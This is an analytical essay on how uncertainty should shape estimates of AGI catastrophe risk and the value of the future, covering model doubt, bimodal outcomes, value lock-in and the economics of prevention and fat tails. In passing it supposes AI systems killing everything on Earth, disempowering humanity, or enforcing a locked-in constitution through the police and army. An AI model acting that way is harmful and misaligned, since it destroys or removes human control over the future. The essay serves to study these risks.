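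Anyone who argues for a high or a low risk relies on a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how AI and society work, and the model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall probability of catastrophe is the average of its probability if the argument is sound and its probability if it isn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

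Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with reports that find a tiny risk, such as those on whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may be even higher than one in a thousand. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

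Doubt raises an estimate near zero because there is almost no room below it, and it lowers an estimate near 100% for the same reason. So Cowen's defenders are right that a forecaster whose model says 99% should usually report something lower. How much lower depends on what she would expect if the model were wrong. Here is the result for two forecasters who are each 80% confident in their models:

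| Chance of catastrophe if the model is wrong | Overall, if the model says 99% | Overall, if the model says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 2% |
| 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 90% | 97% | 19% |

For the pessimist in the top row, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05, which is about 0.80. In every row, doubting her model moves the forecaster's estimate towards what she would believe without it, so the doubt is reassuring only if she has some other reason to expect things to go well.

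As long as the pessimist is 80% confident in her model, her estimate of the risk can't fall below 79%, however low she thinks the risk is if the model is wrong. To get down to 10%, she would have to cut her confidence in the model to about 5%, even if she put the risk at only 5% when the model is wrong. It would take a specific criticism of the model to justify such a large cut, and a general reminder that people are bad at prediction is unlikely to be enough.

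If a forecaster's model is wrong, what she should believe also depends on how it is wrong. The danger recedes if machines are much harder to build than she thought, but it may grow if they behave in ways no researcher expected. Langosco describes a forecaster whose model gives a 99% chance of disaster and who thinks most technical surprises would make things worse. This forecaster still lowers the estimate to 90% because of specific developments that could happen, such as regulation that delays AGI by a decade or faster progress in understanding how AI systems work. None is likely alone, but together they have perhaps a 10% chance of averting disaster.

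Agnosticism also makes it hard to defend the claim that the risk is negligible. *X-Risk Agnosticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who can't tell which approach to the question is right should divide her confidence among several, including some on which the risk is disturbingly high. It treats estimates from about 0.1% to 5% as reasonable for a global existential catastrophe this century. Giving a one-in-ten chance to a model on which the risk is 50% is enough to reach 5%, even if the risk is zero on every other model.

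### Two ways to state a probability

People may also misunderstand each other because they have different conventions for what a stated probability should include. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Under what he calls inside view norms, you report the probability your own model implies. Under Knightian norms, named after the economist Frank Knight, you first allow for flaws and gaps in the model that you can't identify. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating would put the chance at "almost zero" under inside view norms, but might say 10% or 30% under Knightian norms.

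Ngo prefers the Knightian convention for unprecedented events because questions about them may turn out to be bad. For example, someone a century ago might have asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years, but the right answer is unclear if everyone has become digital by then. And someone 200 years ago could hardly have answered "computer science" if asked which science would be advancing fastest in 2023.

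Conversations stall when people use different conventions. One person says the risk is 90%, meaning that she has thought hard and sees almost no way for humanity to survive. The other takes this as a claim to predict the future with 90% reliability, says that nobody can do that, and never asks about her reasons. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He advises the first person to say instead that she sees very few plausible paths to survival. Her listener can then examine those paths, however much he allows for the unknown.

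One commenter doubts that this would have settled the dispute between Cowen and Yudkowsky. In the commenter's view, Cowen thinks societies have prospered by letting people press ahead despite the unknowns, while Yudkowsky thinks AI is too different from earlier technologies for that record to apply. Ngo agrees that people disagree deeply about how to reason, but suspects these disagreements would matter less if people got as far as discussing the details of AI.

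He also says the clearest way to report a Knightian forecast is to give one probability for yes, one for no, and one for everything the forecaster can't model. In practice, people often add the third probability to whichever side doesn't carry the burden of proof, which can make the unknown look safe. Take a forecaster who gives 60% to catastrophe, 10% to survival and 30% to things she can't model. She will put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if people expect her to prove that it is coming, but at 90% on the same evidence if they expect her to prove that humanity will survive.

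## Could the outcomes fall into a few distinct kinds?

People who argue about AGI often talk as if only two outcomes were possible, such as doom and utopia. If they are right, there are fewer outcomes to imagine than if anything could happen, but those outcomes may also differ more from each other.

If the value of the future is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 100 (the best that anyone could achieve), its standard deviation is about 29. If only 0 and 100 are possible, and they are equally likely, the standard deviation is 50, the largest possible on this scale. Even if 100 has a 90% chance and 0 only 10%, the standard deviation is 30.

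### Bostrom's two categories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with early extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without such a catastrophe. The rule ignores differences between OK outcomes, so it works best if those differences are small.

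Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that smaller changes might also last. For example, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and the one they wrote is now hard to change. Bostrom replied by e-mail that the idea of existential risk is more useful the more that likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He called extinction "quite dichotomous" and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. But he conceded that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the future might vary with them.

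In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turn Bostrom's remark into a precise thesis, which they call Dichotomy, and argue against it. Dichotomy is about how much better or worse the universe turns out because of humanity and any intelligent life that comes from it. According to the thesis, the probability distribution for that amount is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". The distribution has one peak at low or near-zero value and another at high value, with little probability between them, whatever anyone does.

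Bostrom may never have believed anything so strong. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests a weaker version in the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper. It concerns lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become very hard to change. In this version, most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, so they would count as existential catastrophes too. He allows for exceptions but thinks the rule could still guide many decisions.

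MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of the strong version. They don't find any of them obviously wrong.

### Would every decent civilisation end up near the best?

Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible will go on to achieve 90%. Civilisations would then be like objects drifting towards a planet, which either escape or get pulled in by its gravity.

MacAskill and Assadi respond with the example of an immortal dictator who holds all the power. Society's future would then depend on what the dictator wants. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even without a dictator, people might make moral mistakes, put their own interests first, or find that earlier decisions had limited their choices.

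A subtler argument for convergence is that if AGI makes people enormously rich, nearly all resources might end up serving moral aims. Suppose each extra unit a person spends on herself adds less to her satisfaction than the one before, but each unit she spends on doing good adds about the same. If the xth unit she spends on herself adds 1,000/x and every unit she spends on doing good adds 1, she will spend 1,000 units on herself and everything else on doing good. With a fortune of a million units, she will spend 99.9% of it on doing good, even if she is not especially generous.

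MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied. Someone might want to collect as many stars as possible. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of growth can satisfy them all. People who do spend their fortunes on moral aims may also be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, build endless temples to their favoured god.

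In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people would come to agree, even after long thought and with advice from very capable AI. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what they ultimately want. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might be a featureless bliss with hardly any wishes, which someone who values satisfying people's wishes would consider a poor life. People whose aims seem close now may end up wanting very different things, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

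The record of moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. We judge past values by modern ones, so history will naturally look like progress towards our own. Many groups also won better treatment by protesting on their own behalf, but chickens, people who don't exist yet, and digital minds designed never to complain can't do that.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* is more hopeful about agreement, arguing that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than advance a particular cause, should move towards the same moral views as they pool their evidence. The argument doesn't apply if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows. But if most powerful people did want to do whatever is right, the futures they would create might be alike. They could still agree on a mistaken view of what is good, so the argument supports a narrow range of outcomes more than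 a good one.

MacAskill also estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. We can't tell from this estimate alone how many peaks he expects. An average of 7% could come from a 7% chance of a near-perfect future and a 93% chance of a near-worthless one, which would fit Dichotomy. It could also come from near certainty that the future will be 7% as good as possible, with no high peak.

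### Is there a limit to how good things can get?

MacAskill and Assadi accept that, by common sense, a world of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, on an Earth they have restored to health, seems to have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. Intuitively, nobody should swap that world for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better still. If even the best possible future is not much better than this world, most futures that avoid disaster might be nearly as good as the best.

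The version they examine adds up everyone's wellbeing and applies a function that always rises but levels off:

V = f(Σ vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is person i's wellbeing, V is the value of the outcome, and f could be a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. If value is 100 × tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing in suitable units, then a tenfold increase in W from 2 to 20 raises the value only from about 96 to almost exactly 100.

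The ceiling supports Dichotomy only if it is at the right height. If it is too high, most futures will fall well short of it. If it is too low, the present world is already close to it and a long future can't add much. A ceiling also makes the value of an action depend on how many happy aliens or ancient people there have been, which seems absurd. If there have been very many, anything humanity does changes the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the ceiling hardly affects how we should compare our options.

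Bad futures pose the bigger problem. Making a paradise ten times larger may not make it anything like ten times better, but making a hell ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but none to how bad, bad futures could range from slightly worse than nothing to almost unimaginably awful, with no reason to cluster at one point. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future would be so much worse than the best is good that even a tiny chance of it could make the expected value of human survival negative. Someone who believes goodness is limited in this way might then have to favour extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

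One of the paper's readers doubts that the future will contain many lives worse than nothing, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten people who care about it. The argument applies only to beings that can choose to die, which farm animals can't do and digital minds might not be able to do.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

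The remaining defence, which needs neither convergence nor a ceiling, is that one use of matter and energy may be vastly better than any other. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this hypothetical best use valorium. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever hardware produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that filled space with it would score near 100, and one that did almost anything else with the same resources would score near 0. Their precise version requires the other worthwhile uses to be, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the best ones.

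They warn against inferring that nearly all likely ways of arranging matter are worthless from the fact that nearly all possible ways are. Hardly any possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes working cars. Some of the counting arguments about AI goals contain the same mistake.

If pleasure is what matters, the evidence is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness seem to grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and pleasure may work similarly. Both could be true, since holding your newborn child may be many times better than eating ice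 cream even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience possible, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so someone who prefers the ten good years doesn't think the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times better than the best she has known. But people didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, so we may be unable to imagine how good an experience could get. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about valorium, which seems right, since the question is about every possible kind of mind and nearly all the evidence comes from human pleasure.

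### Sharing out the stars

Even if valorium exists, different groups might divide up the resources. If the groups that produce it control 30% of the stars, the future is worth about 30, but their share could also be 10% or 70%. Such a division could last, because the distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill and Assadi add that each person might also split her resources among selfish, good and mistaken aims.

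A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that dividing resources among a vast number of groups would make the total value more predictable. Suppose each group is equally likely to achieve 0% or 100% of the value possible with its share, independently of the others. With one group, the standard deviation of the total is 50 percentage points. With two equal groups it is about 35, and with ten thousand it is 0.5, so almost every future in which humanity survives long enough to spread achieves about 50% of the possible value. The commenter concludes that avoiding extinction before the division would then matter most.

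The groups probably wouldn't be independent, though, because they would share a history and perhaps AI systems descended from the same few models. If the correlation between any two groups is 0.5, the standard deviation can't fall below about 35 no matter how many groups there are, because shared influences don't average out, just as polling errors shared across states don't.

### Averaging rival views

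The other general objection to Dichotomy is that we should be unsure whether it is true. Suppose someone gives half her credence to a two-point view, on which 0 and 100 are equally likely and nothing else is possible, and half to a uniform view, on which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The probability of a value between 10 and 90 is zero on the two-point view and 80% on the uniform view, so her own probability is the average, 40%. To lower it to 5%, she would have to be about 94% sure of the two-point view.

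That 40% is only her credence. If the two-point view is true, no real future lies in the middle, but she can't plan as though she knew that.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is "too quick", because the stakes might be much greater if Dichotomy is true. Suppose the best future is worth 10,000 on the two-point view but only 100 on the uniform one. She then gives a 25% chance to 10,000, and the rest of her probability lies between 0 and 100. That range is the bottom 1% of the full scale, so her forecast again has two peaks.

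To decide whether the stakes really differ like that, we have to compare amounts of value between moral theories that disagree about what is valuable, and philosophers have no agreed way to do this. MacAskill and Assadi consider five methods. Under all five, the best futures are no better with a ceiling on value than without one, but under two of them, the best futures are better if valorium exists.

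They object that these two methods lead to absurd results. Suppose a theory gets more influence because it implies that the best use of resources is a thousand times better than most other uses. A theory that puts the figure at a hundred thousand then gets more influence still, and one that puts it at ten billion gets even more. Unless theories become implausible as fast as their stakes rise, the most extreme theory anyone can think of always dominates. This is a good reason to distrust both methods, although it doesn't establish which method to use instead.

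Some of the uncertainty doesn't raise this problem. People can disagree about whether groups will divide the stars among themselves or one ruler will take them all, while agreeing on how good each result would be. Averaging over disagreements like these does give intermediate estimates of how good the future will be.

The low peak is also easier to defend than the high one. Extinction would end everything humanity might have done, so futures that include it are likely to be close together in value. Futures in which civilisation survives have no similarly definite reason to cluster at one point near the top. A forecaster could reasonably expect a spike near 0 and a broad range above it. If she gives the spike 20% and spreads the rest evenly from 0 to 100, 64% of her probability lies between 10 and 90.

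### A halt, a strange world or a compromise

Michael Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, also thinks there are two kinds of future, but he divides them by how much the world changes. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a natural barrier or people deliberately stop it, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange, with digital minds, self-replicating space probes and things nobody has thought of. He sees no plausible world in which AI transforms everything and factory farms carry on. He argues that AGI would replace human labour and judgement in every field, not just speed up research. He would expect nearly everyone to be out of work even if AI stopped improving at the level of a very able person.

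His strange futures aren't all equally good. They include one in which AI kills everything on Earth and others in which it treats every creature well. Someone who accepted his two kinds of world would still have to ask how good the strange kind would be.

A commenter replies that technology develops unevenly. Someone in 1965 would have been puzzled to hear that people would one day carry immensely powerful computers in their pockets, yet no astronaut would have gone further than the Moon. Another commenter thinks people might keep wanting meat from real animals, since many already find cultivated meat (grown from cells) unnatural. Dickens accepts that it is reasonable to call AI too unpredictable to plan around, but he objects to people who confidently predict a technological revolution and then assume that laws and politics will stay the same.

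The blogger Lovre, in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, expects more in-between outcomes, in which the future looks more like the present and many different parties reach compromises. Lovre contrasts this with a deliberately simplified version of a story common on LessWrong, in which a very powerful AI arrives fairly soon and either everyone dies because engineers haven't solved alignment or something like utopia follows because they have.

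Lovre gives several reasons to expect a smaller peak at 0. AI would improve gradually, and weaker systems would probably have made the world more resilient before any AI could permanently disempower humanity. An AI could be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at everything else. People would also find it easier to trade with AIs than many suppose. Lovre expects a smaller peak at 100 too, because although alignment may be fairly easy, Lovre doubts that humanity would attempt anything as ambitious as working out what it would want after ideal reflection and then building it. Lovre calls this a "quick and dirty" list and doesn't estimate how much each reason matters.

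Compromise could also lead to a better than middling future. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the most likely route to a mostly great future is trade between groups with different values, only some of whom care about what is best. They add that this would work only under the right conditions.

### What would narrow the range, and what would widen it?

Competition could narrow the range of outcomes. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, says that MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its wishes. Or, with nobody in charge, competition might make the "fittest" values the most common. If competition were strong enough, it would hardly matter who was ahead at the start. But the values that survive competition may not be good ones, so all the futures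 could end up similarly poor. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that competition will be that strong, because people who understand it could agree to restrain it.

Physics limits how good or bad the future can be, because a given amount of energy can support only so much computation and there are only so many ways to arrange the matter within reach. But these limits are so loose that they rule out almost none of the futures people argue about.

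Lock-in can widen the range of outcomes for people who live before it and narrow the range for people who live after it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adopts a definition on which something becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The range can be wider beforehand because lock-in can make the effects of accidents permanent. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to take power, and their aims would lead to futures worth 20 and 80. If later generations undo whatever the winner does and always end up around 50, the contest adds no spread. If the winner can make those aims permanent, the future is worth either 20 or 80, and the standard deviation is 30.

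Until now, rulers have died and their successors have changed course. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. As MacAskill describes it, whoever is in charge would build an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. Copies stored in many places would protect it from accidents. The rulers could reload the original from time to time and have it check that later versions hadn't drifted. Alternatively, a dictator could live on as a digital copy, or design citizens who approve of the regime, which would make repression unnecessary.

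Whose values these are could depend on luck. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who at first secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find a way to keep it for another twenty, and gets AGI before those twenty years are over. The contents of a constitution might depend just as much on luck if its drafters were in a hurry.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that even an AGI could keep its values fixed. It would keep learning about the world, and new evidence might change how it pursued its goals, or even how it understood the words in its constitution. Comparing later versions with the original would partly address this, but the original would have to apply those words to situations its makers never imagined, and there might be no clear fact about what they would have wanted.

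MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. A fall of that size would reduce the standard deviation by about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100, even though he thinks lock-in this century is fairly likely.

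Lock-in seems a stronger reason to expect a wide range of outcomes than convergence is to expect a narrow one. People already try to make their wishes outlast them, and AGI could remove the obstacles that have usually stopped them from succeeding. For values to converge, powerful people would have to want to do what is right and reach similar conclusions about what that is.

### When the average outcome never happens

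The choice between one peak and two affects which actions are worth taking. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, with a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian rule would make every later century 5% worse. To compare the options, they split the effect of an action x into two parts:

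change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if people avoid one, and b is the baseline, here having no world government. If a future without the government is worth 100 points, the lower risk adds 0.01 × 100, or 1 point, and the worse future subtracts 5. The world government therefore does 4 points of harm overall, although it is the better choice under Maxipok. If Dichotomy were true, no government could make the future 5% worse without ruining it, and only the change in risk would matter.

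Two peaks also make the average a bad thing to plan for. Suppose we rate how much AI changes ordinary life from 0 to 100, and a plan works only if the result is within 10 points of what the planner expected. If every result is equally likely, a plan made for 50 works 20% of the time, twice as often as one made for 0. But if only 0 and 100 are possible and each is equally likely, the plan made for 50 never works, while a plan made for either end works half the time.

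Dickens thinks some animal campaigners have made a plan like this. They expect AGI to make cultivated meat cheap, and they are preparing for farm lobbies to keep it off the market. If AI stalls, he would rather they worked on ordinary causes such as welfare reforms. If it doesn't, he thinks they should try to affect AGI itself, for example by campaigning to pause its development or influencing which beings it has compassion for. One reader replies that if the world becomes that strange, what campaigners do now will probably have little effect on how it treats animals, so most of the good they can do is in futures where less changes.

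## Does a wider range of outcomes call for more preparation?

Uncertainty matters to a decision only if some possible outcome would change which action is best. Suppose a government can keep offline copies of its land and pension records for $1 million a year. The risk of fire, flood and burglary makes the copies worth at least $5 million a year, and a wave of automated hacking after AGI could make them worth $5 billion. The government should keep the copies even if officials have no idea where in that range the true value lies, because even the lowest value exceeds the cost.

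An outcome also doesn't affect the decision if nobody can do anything about it. To compare two plans, a planner multiplies the difference between their results in each outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds up the products. If both plans lead to the same result, the difference is zero, however terrible that result is. For example, the economist William Nordhaus notes that if no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, they have no bearing on which policy is best (Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*).

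### When harm grows faster than severity

Harm is convex if each extra unit of severity does more damage than the one before. Job losses may work like this, because families can live on savings and help from relatives when a few people are out of work, but not when nearly everyone they know is.

Suppose harm is the square of severity. If severity is certain to be 10, harm is 100. An even chance of 0 or 20 has the same average severity but an average harm of 200, because 20 squared is 400. A measure that halves severity reduces harm by 75 in the first case, from 100 to 25, and average harm by 150 in the second, from 200 to 50. If the measure takes resources equivalent to 100 units of harm, it is worthwhile only when the outcome is uncertain.

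Harm here is the square of severity, so expected harm equals the square of the mean severity plus the variance, and each extra unit of variance adds one unit of expected harm. If harm were proportional to severity, the spread wouldn't matter, and halving severity would reduce expected harm by 5 in both cases.

Extinction can reverse the result, because it caps harm for anyone who thinks nothing could be worse. Suppose a severity of 10 already kills everyone, so harm never exceeds 100. The even chance of 0 or 20 then gives an average harm of only 50, and halving severity doesn't reduce it, because everyone still dies at 10. When severity is certain to be 10, halving it still reduces harm by 75.

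Some preparations also stop working when things get bad enough. Suppose the ceiling is removed, and a sea wall works fully against floods up to a severity of 10 but not at all against higher ones. The wall saves 100 if severity is certain to be 10. If severity will instead be either 0 or 20, the expected harm doubles, but the wall saves nothing because there is either no flood or one too high for it to stop.

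A wider range of outcomes might still justify a different wall. Say the low wall costs 60 and a wall that works up to a severity of 20 costs 150. If the severity is certain to be 10, the low wall is better, with a net gain of 40. If the severity could be either 0 or 20, the high wall saves 200 on average, for a net gain of 50. But if the high wall costs 250, building neither is best.

*Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) cites a general rule from Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz that covers such cases. If the benefit of a little more preparation, plotted against severity, forms a convex curve, then spreading the outcomes out around the same average increases the best amount of preparation. The savings from halving severity follow a convex curve, but the savings from the low wall do not, because they climb to 100 and then drop to zero.

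### Saving for a bad year

Economists worked out much of this theory by studying why people save. Suppose someone earns 10 this year and will earn 10 next year, and her satisfaction each year is the logarithm of what she spends. An extra unit is worth 1/10 to her when she is spending 10, and 1/5 when she is spending 5. If she earns no interest and isn't impatient, she saves nothing. If next year's income is instead equally likely to be 4 or 16, she saves about 1.6. Without savings, an extra unit next year would be worth more to her than it is this year if she earns 4, and less if she earns 16, but the increase is larger than the decrease.

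This extra saving, which economists call precautionary, requires more than a dislike of risk. Hayne Leland in 1968 and Agnar Sandmo in 1970 linked it to a more specific condition, that the value of an extra unit falls more and more slowly as spending rises (a convex function). If that value fell in a straight line instead, the high value in the poor year and the low value in the rich year would average out to the value at the midpoint. She would then save nothing extra, even though she would pay to be rid of the risk.

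Kimball therefore distinguishes risk aversion, which is how much someone dislikes uncertainty, from prudence, "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself in the face of uncertainty". If v is the satisfaction she gets from next year's spending, he measures prudence by

prudence = −v‴ / v″

where v″ is how fast the value of an extra unit changes as she spends more, and v‴ is how fast v″ changes. For a small risk, the extra wealth she would need to go on spending as much as before is about half the variance times her prudence. In the example, her prudence is 0.2 when she spends 10. A risk of gaining or losing 1 therefore calls for about 0.1 more wealth, and a risk of gaining or losing 2 calls for about 0.4.

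### Why prudent people may spend less on prevention

Savings help whatever goes wrong, but money spent on prevention may not. Courbage, Peter and colleagues, in *Prevention and Precaution*, divide prevention into self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, found that prudence and self-protection tend to be "opponents rather than allies".

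A homeowner who pays for better wiring has less money left if the house burns down anyway, when she would need it most. Prudent people mind this more than others, so they may prefer to keep the money.

Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, give a condition under which a risk-averse person still spends more on prevention than someone who cares only about averages. Let L be the size of the loss, and let p be the probability of loss that remains once the second person has spent what she thinks best. If prudence is positive and falls as wealth rises, it is enough that

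prudence ≤ (1 − 2p) / (pL)

where prudence is measured at the wealth left after the loss. For someone with a logarithmic utility function, like the saver above, this holds for a loss of half her wealth if p is at most 25%, and for a loss of 90% if p is at most 5%.

The condition can't hold for a prudent person if p is above one half, because making a very likely loss slightly less likely makes the result harder to predict. Cutting the probability of loss from 90% to 80% raises the variance by more than three quarters, while cutting it from 10% to 5% almost halves the variance.

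Some evidence suggests that real people behave this way. Mayrhofer and Schmitz's *Prudence and Prevention* compared people's attitudes to risk with their use of flu vaccines and mammograms, and found that prudence reduced prevention among people over 60.

For AGI, though, there are two reasons to doubt that prudence justifies less prevention. First, governments that prepare for AGI would mostly pay before the danger arrives. *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* (Menegatti, 2009) found that prudence increases prevention when people pay in one period to reduce a risk in the next, since paying early doesn't leave them poorer when the loss comes. Second, money saved on prevention is useful only if someone survives to spend it, so the argument for less prevention fails if the loss is human extinction.

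### Very unlikely, very bad outcomes

So far the worst outcome has been a known number. When nobody knows how bad things could get, a lot depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if these probabilities shrink at least exponentially as outcomes get more extreme, and fat if they shrink more slowly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares one of each for global warming by the end of the century:

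| Warming of at least | Probability with the thin tail | Probability with the fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The two curves nearly agree about 4.5°C, but the fat-tailed one makes 20°C almost 400 times as likely.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that forecasts of unprecedented events tend to have fat tails. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, a forecaster has to estimate its standard deviation from limited data. The true value may be much larger than her estimate, and averaging over the possible values gives a distribution with fatter tails than any bell curve. More data would help, but disasters are rare, so forecasters have the least data about the outcomes that matter most.

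Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable, without limit, as people approach having nothing. Worse disasters are less likely, but their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything they have to guarantee a little consumption in the future. Weitzman drew the milder conclusion that economists can't trust a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the extremes.

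He listed "runaway computer systems" among about six other possible catastrophes that might deserve the same analysis, though he thought none was nearly as critical as climate change. His argument about limited data seems to fit AGI well.

### What the critics of the dismal theorem showed

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorts the objections by whether they concern the theorem's relevance to policy, its fat tails, or its assumption about the value of consumption.

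Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, make an objection of the first sort by showing that even when the theorem applies, the best amount to spend on protection can be finite. The first unit people set aside may be infinitely valuable, but once they have set some aside they can no longer end up with nothing, so further units are worth much less. Millner replies that this assumes people can store consumption with certainty. Cutting emissions only changes the odds, and he shows that the infinite value can then return even if people are only moderately averse to risk. Work on AI safety, like cutting emissions, only changes the odds.

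Nordhaus questions the assumption of fat tails, using data on how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, mostly because of wars and collapses in commodity prices. But larger falls became rarer quickly enough that the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as economists usually assume. This is useful evidence about how economies cope with disasters, but weaker evidence about AGI, because no such record can include a disaster that left nobody to measure output.

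Millner thinks only the objection about the value of consumption succeeds. Pindyck argues that an extra unit of consumption can be extremely valuable to someone who is starving, but not infinitely valuable. If its value is finite, a fat tail doesn't always justify more spending than a thin one.

Pindyck's simple model illustrates this. Warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, which makes an extra unit (1 + T)² times as valuable as it would be without warming. Suppose this value stops rising at some temperature, because people have by then lost nearly everything. The average value of an extra unit, which indicates how much it is worth spending to limit the damage, is then:

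| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

If the value stops rising at 6°C, the thin tail gives the stronger reason to act, even though average warming is 2°C with the thin tail and 3°C with the fat one. This is because the thin-tailed curve gives about twice as much probability to warming between 2°C and 4.5°C, and warming beyond 6°C counts no more than warming of 6°C.

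The table also supports Weitzman's answer to his critics. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he accepted that economists can easily remove the infinity, but said the result would then depend on exactly how they removed it. In the table, moving the limit from 6°C to 20°C raises the thin-tail figure by about a sixth but more than doubles the fat-tail figure.

An example from his original paper shows how large the effect can be. Weitzman values civilisation at some multiple of a year's consumption per person. If the multiple is 1,000, his formula implies that people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100, roughly what studies suggest for a single human life, the figure is 33%. Both would be enormous sacrifices, but choosing between them depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure. A fat tail is therefore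 a good reason to look hard at the worst outcomes, but it can't by itself determine how much to spend on them. People who can't agree on the missing numbers need a way to choose without them.

### Acting now or waiting to learn

People can prepare in stages, and they may know more later. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why the chance of learning more should make people warier of steps they can't undo. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it floods the valley, it can't get the valley back, whatever it learns afterwards. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

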